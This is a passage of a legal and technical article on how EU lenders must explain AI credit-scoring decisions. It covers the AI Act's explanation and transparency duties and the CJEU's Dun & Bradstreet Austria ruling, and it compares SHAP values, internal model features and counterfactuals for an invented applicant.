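Legislators postponed only parts of Chapter III, so the delay does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page includes the July amendments and shows no change. Article 86 therefore still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave consumers the same date before the postponement.

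Applicants may not be able to use the right yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger on the wording, but the question appears to be untested.

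Under Article 111, the Act applies to private firms' high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so a bank that launched a scoring network in 2026 and kept its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. However, the recital on this grace period mostly concerns selling and certifying systems, so a court might limit the exemption to those duties.

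Routine retraining on new data may not count as a significant change if the bank planned for it, but replacing boosted trees with a transaction network almost certainly would. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch complex models before December 2027, while there is the least official guidance on explaining them.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by the late arrival of harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard on transparency or oversight, banks have no official measure of whether an explanation makes a score interpretable.

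Guidance is late as well. The Commission was supposed to explain the high-risk classification by February 2026 but published its draft for consultation only on 19 May. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that other guidelines will follow to help firms comply. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation, transparency and oversight, but does not specifically require any on Article 86.

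### A score that loan officers can interpret

Article 13 requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include the system's limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

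For the invented applicant with a risk score of 1.625, a loan officer first needs to know that the bank refuses anyone above 0.85, and how often past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. A table of scores and default rates supplies this information, which SHAP values and internal features do not. A provider that left out this table would probably breach Article 13, however well it explained individual scores.

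The officer may also need to know why this applicant scored 1.625. For boosted trees, SHAP values should be enough if the instructions name the reference population and explain that a SHAP value is not advice on what to change. For a network that reads 400 payments, SHAP values for groups of payments could still be enough. A feature report would be better if it identified a pattern that the grouped values don't show, such as overdraft fees soon after a salary payment.

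The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", a demanding standard for feature labels. If the bank knows that its "gambling merchants" feature also responds to prepaid card top-ups, it has to tell the officer. It should also state how much of each score the features leave unexplained. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13. This shows that the techniques are relevant, but the guide has no official force and cannot establish that a particular technique is enough to comply.

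Under Article 14, the system's provider must enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains no requirement that a person review every application, so a bank may refuse applicants automatically if its oversight matches the risk.

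A bank that uses SHAP is unlikely to breach Article 14 for that reason alone, because the Act measures compliance against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Researchers still disagree about how far to trust sparse autoencoders, and supervisors have barely discussed them. The word "available" could be read as requiring the best interpretation tools that exist, in which case banks might one day have to use internal features.

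Both kinds of explanation could worsen automation bias, as fuller explanations seemed to do in Belton and colleagues' experiment with members of the public. Trained loan officers may be less prone to it, but a clearly worded label such as "overdrawn after payday" might still reassure them more than it should.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts correct interpretation and awareness of automation bias among the abilities that Article 14 requires of overseers. A bank can test both by giving officers past applications in which the model made a known error. Suppose that officers with SHAP values catch 24 of 40 errors and officers with a feature report catch 30. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is

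√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.10

so it could easily be chance. With 200 errors per group and the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 0.05 and the result would be convincing. The bank should also include correct decisions, because officers who reject everything would catch every error. A test like this would be much better evidence of compliance than the choice of technique.

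### Documentation of the system's logic

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that lets an authority assess whether the system complies. For a bank, that authority is normally its financial supervisor. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

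The more sensible reading of the last item is that the provider must explain which inputs matter and how the main parts of the system contribute. A literal reading would be impossible to satisfy for a neural network, since nobody can state the relevance of each of 330 million weights. Average SHAP values across many applicants would cover the inputs. For a transaction network, a feature report could also show which patterns the network has learned and which of them raise predicted risk.

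Neither could serve as the whole document, because the annex also requires the origin of the training data, the assumptions about the people the system will assess, the test results and an assessment of the oversight measures. A transaction network turns each payment into tokens, processes them in sequence and estimates the risk of late payment. This general logic may even be easier to explain without internal features.

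Internal features are most useful here as evidence of a model's limitations. If a feature showed that the network responded to shortened merchant names, as in the invented validation case, the bank could document the fault, the affected customers and the correction. A supervisor would learn more from that record than from a long list of well-labelled features.

Since the July amendments, smaller lenders, including start-ups and companies somewhat above the usual limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, may use a simplified form for the Annex IV information, but they still have to demonstrate compliance.

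### The applicant's right to an explanation

Of these duties, only the one in Article 86 requires a lender to give applicants an explanation of their own case. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on applicants, and they consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

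A SHAP chart or a feature report cannot explain the system's role, because that role depends on the bank's procedure. Two banks could use the same network, one to refuse people automatically and the other to decide which files an officer reads first. The "main elements" of the decision may include an officer's assessment as well as the score. Where the score determined the decision, either method can help identify those elements.

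For the invented applicant, an adequate explanation might read:

> A computer model scored the last six months of payments on your account. We automatically refuse applications that score above 0.85, and yours scored 1.625. The main elements were eleven payments to betting sites, and overdraft fees within three days of your March and April salaries. Without those fees, your score would have been about 0.56.

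The first two sentences come from the bank's procedure, and the third from SHAP values or internal features. The last sentence comes from rerunning the model without the fees, and may be the most useful to the applicant.

Article 86 does not expressly require that last sentence. But according to a recital, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. This favours explanations that refer to payments the applicant can check, and counts against sending only the label of an internal feature.

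The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only so far as other EU law does not already provide it, and data-protection and consumer-credit law both give some rights to an explanation. Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, according to an academic contribution published by AlgoSoc. It could matter most where an officer makes the final decision based on a score, since the data-protection rules on automated decisions centre on those made without a person.

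Another gap could affect an applicant like the Finnish one, whose lender relied on an outside scoring service. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer". In the European Commission's example, a credit agency is the deployer and a separate lender uses the score. The agency takes no decision, and the lender may not be a deployer if it receives only the score. The applicant might then have no claim under Article 86 against either, unless a court treats the lender's use of the score as use of the system.

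The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is in use is in the postponed part of the Act, so applicants may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Breaches of Article 86 are not on the Act's list of those that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalties for them depend on national law.

### Building on a general-purpose model

A bank that builds its scoring system on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, depends on what that model's provider discloses. Under Article 53, the provider must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes:

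- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable

None of this information is enough for a bank to explain a decision from the model's internal features. A parameter count of 9 billion, for example, does not show how the model responded to a missed rent payment. The list does not include the parameters themselves, the activations or any report on internal features, and Article 53 also protects the provider's trade secrets. With a closed model, the bank can only use tests on inputs and outputs, including SHAP.

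Article 25 offers a better route to internal access. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and "technical access" that the provider needs in order to comply. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty subject to large fines. A bank could use this duty to ask for a feature report, or to ask to ablate features on the supplier's machines. The supplier could reply that tests on inputs and outputs are enough, since the agreement has to reflect only the generally acknowledged state of the art. That argument will probably succeed as long as SHAP is the accepted tool.

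Suppliers may prefer to avoid credit scoring. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidance means that the high-risk duties will apply to a company offering a multi-purpose system unless it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its contracts, marketing and documentation. If the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk use and a bank turns the system into a credit scorer anyway, the supplier does not have to provide documents or technical access. The bank would then have the full duties of a provider for a system whose internals it could not inspect.

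An open-weight model gives the bank access to its internals, but developers who release a model with its parameters under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the duty to supply the Annex XII information. The bank might therefore be able to trace a score through the network but lack the facts about training data that its Annex IV documentation requires. It can still seek a written agreement with the developer under Article 25, though a developer that gives its model away may have little interest in negotiating one.

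## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria judgment on explaining a credit score

EU data-protection law already entitles applicants to an explanation of many automated refusals, so they do not have to wait for Article 86 of the AI Act. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit score, and national courts have to follow its interpretation.

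### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judges call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. D&B had already given CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B still disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that D&B had disclosed enough.

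CK challenged the city in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert concluded that D&B had to disclose the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

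The court had good reason to want D&B's information checked, because the score D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how detailed an explanation must be, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

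Before Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's probability of repayment and a lender "draws strongly" on that figure. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency as well as the lender then has to comply with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

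An agency in D&B's position therefore can't leave the explanation to its customer. The same reasoning would help someone like the Finnish applicant of 2015, who might have no claim under Article 86.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The judges began by comparing the wording across languages. The equivalents of "meaningful" range from "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese to "relevant" in Romanian, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles" for "logic". The judges used these wordings to build their test, which requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

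The judges also considered the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only in some cases, and people subject to them can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges therefore recognised a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, following Richard de la Tour (2024) in *Opinion of Advocate General*, the adviser's opinion in the case.

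The explanation also has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A company can't meet that standard merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. This weakens the position of the Viennese expert, who had listed the formula as part of the minimum information. A company also can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The judges drew on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, which advise companies to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision.

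As one example for credit profiles, the judges said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not use the term.

In that passage, the judges wrote that the Austrian court "could, inter alia" reach this finding, so a counterfactual is one option among several, and the national court decides. They also called a counterfactual sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which concerns how an explanation is worded. They did not say that a counterfactual alone would cover everything the person has to be told.

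The judges did not endorse the list of other scores that the expert had proposed for verification. They held that a person can check the accuracy of their own data under a separate part of Article 15, and that D&B had to explain how it produced the assessment actually used against CK, including why it differed from the score she was sent. A lender that explained a simple imitation of its model would fail this requirement, and one that explained this year's retrained model to someone refused last year might fail it too. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, so a bank should keep old versions of its model and of any SAE it uses to explain decisions.

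### Secrets go to the authority or the court

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority, whose staff are bound by professional secrecy, or to the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see, but its decision should not leave the applicant with no information.

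This gives internal features a use outside the applicant's letter. A bank could give the authority its SAE, the attribution graph for the refusal and the results of ablating the features, and the authority's specialists could test whether the letter matches what the network did. They would also need to rerun the credit model to do this. With SHAP, the material to protect is more likely to be the reference population, which consists of other people's records.

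### Three answers for one applicant

Suppose the invented applicant with a risk score of 1.625 asks the bank for the logic behind the refusal. The bank automatically refuses everyone who scores above 0.85, so the right to an explanation applies. The bank considers three answers.

| Answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Active internal features | Overdrawn after payday, strength 2; gambling merchants, strength 1; 8% of the score unexplained |
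| Ranked SHAP values | Payments to gambling merchants, 0.513; overdraft fees, 0.156; salary payments, 0.156 |
| Counterfactual | Without the two overdraft fees that closely followed your March and April salaries, your score would have been about 0.56 and we would have accepted you |

The feature list fails, although there is a respectable argument for it. The CJEU asked for the procedure actually applied, and only this answer describes anything that happened inside the network. Its labels are also in ordinary words. But the judges require an explanation from which people can understand which of their data were used, and the applicant can't tell from "gambling merchants, strength 1" which payments the bank means. A strength of 2 means nothing to someone outside the bank. Sending the full attribution graph would be worse, since it comes close to the detailed description of every step that the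 judges rejected.

The SHAP list does better, because it names kinds of data in the applicant's account. It would fail outright if the bank used conditional SHAP and the list attributed influence to a variable that the model did not use. Even with interventional SHAP, the list does not show how the data affected the score, and "salary payments" is as misleading here as in a US notice.

Applicants could also misread the numbers. An applicant who subtracted the 0.156 for overdraft fees from 1.625 would expect a score of about 1.47 without them, still far above the limit. The true figure is 0.56. The SHAP value is much smaller than the actual change because it depends on the reference population and because SHAP assigns half of the joint effect to the salaries. A SHAP value therefore can't replace the variation that the CJEU described. A ranked list probably doesn't pass as it stands, but it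 might with a few sentences on what the figures mean and how each kind of payment counted.

The counterfactual is the strongest of the three. It refers to two lines on a bank statement, anyone can understand it, and it gives the applicant something to contest. If the bank charged the fees by mistake, the applicant knows that the mistake decided the case. The bank can also prove the counterfactual by running the model again on the altered record.

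On its own, though, it leaves out the eleven betting payments, which raised the score by more than half a point. It also isn't the only true counterfactual. If each fee has the same effect, and so does each bet, the model gives these results:

| Change to the record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.625 | Refused |
| No betting payments | 1.06 | Refused |
| No overdraft fees | 0.56 | Accepted |
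| Both fees charged in mid-month instead | 0.56 | Accepted |
| One fee and five betting payments fewer | 0.84 | Accepted |

A bank can choose which row to report, much as it can choose a reference population for SHAP, and it may prefer the least awkward one. For the Finnish applicant, the most useful counterfactual would have been about his sex or mother tongue, although he could have acted on it only by complaining. A bank that reported only changes the applicant could make would have hidden that counterfactual.

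Some models make short counterfactuals hard to find. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, changing four input variables was rarely enough to get a complex model to accept an applicant. For most applicants, a statement of what would have reversed the decision might list dozens of changes, too many to be concise. The judges did not settle whether a different score counts as a "different result". If a court accepts that it does, the bank could instead report how far a few changes would have moved the score.

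So the counterfactual passes if the bank also states that a model scored six months of payments, that the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.85, and that the betting payments counted too but would not have changed the outcome on their own. The letter sketched for Article 86 already contains most of this. The bank should keep the counterfactual in the past tense, since a retrained model may treat the same record differently.

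### From a feature to the applicant's payments

The bank can use an internal feature in this answer if it converts the feature into a statement about the applicant's own data. The replacement test described for US notices does this for the "gambling merchants" feature, so the bank can write that the eleven betting payments raised the score by about 0.56.

The test reruns only the credit model, so the truth of that sentence does not depend on the SAE. The feature was used only to help choose which data to vary.

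The features can narrow the search considerably. With 400 payments, there are 79,800 possible pairs, and an analyst could test them all and find the two fees. But there are 10.6 million groups of three, and testing every group of thirteen is not feasible. The two features point to thirteen payments, which form only 8,192 combinations. SHAP values for groups of payments also narrow the search, but only if somebody has grouped the payments correctly.

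The conversion doesn't always work. A feature may be faintly active across hundreds of payments, without any small group of them being responsible. If it tracks wages that arrive a little later each month, the bank can still list the dates and test what happens when they are regular. But if nobody can describe what the feature responds to in terms of the record, the bank has no statement to send. And if the SAE has no feature for late rent, the search will never test changes to it. The reported change would still be true, but a smaller change might have been enough.

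Storing feature strengths may create further duties. The judges noted that the GDPR's rules on information cover personal data that a company generates itself. A stored entry such as "gambling merchants, strength 1" under an applicant's name is arguably such data, so the applicant could ask for a copy and dispute it. The GDPR also bars automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, with narrow exceptions. If a bank found a feature for religious donations and the score changed when it ablated the feature, it would have evidence that it was breaking this rule, though a bank that never checked might be breaking it without knowing.

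### Developments up to December 2026

In a later ruling, on 19 March 2026, the CJEU allowed companies to refuse access requests made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. Someone who asks why a bank refused them so that they can contest the refusal has a different purpose.

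The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, would amend the articles on abusive requests and automated decisions but not Article 15. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

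At present, a bank can justify an automated refusal as necessary for a contract, but that justification is open to doubt if an officer could have decided instead. The change most relevant to lenders is a recital in a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that would allow a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it. If the recital stays in the final text, banks may refuse more people automatically, and more people will be entitled to an explanation.

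A European Parliament committee draft largely preserves the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the Parliament's position in February, and its negotiations with the member states can start only then. Until they finish, the wording that the CJEU interpreted in CK's case remains in force.
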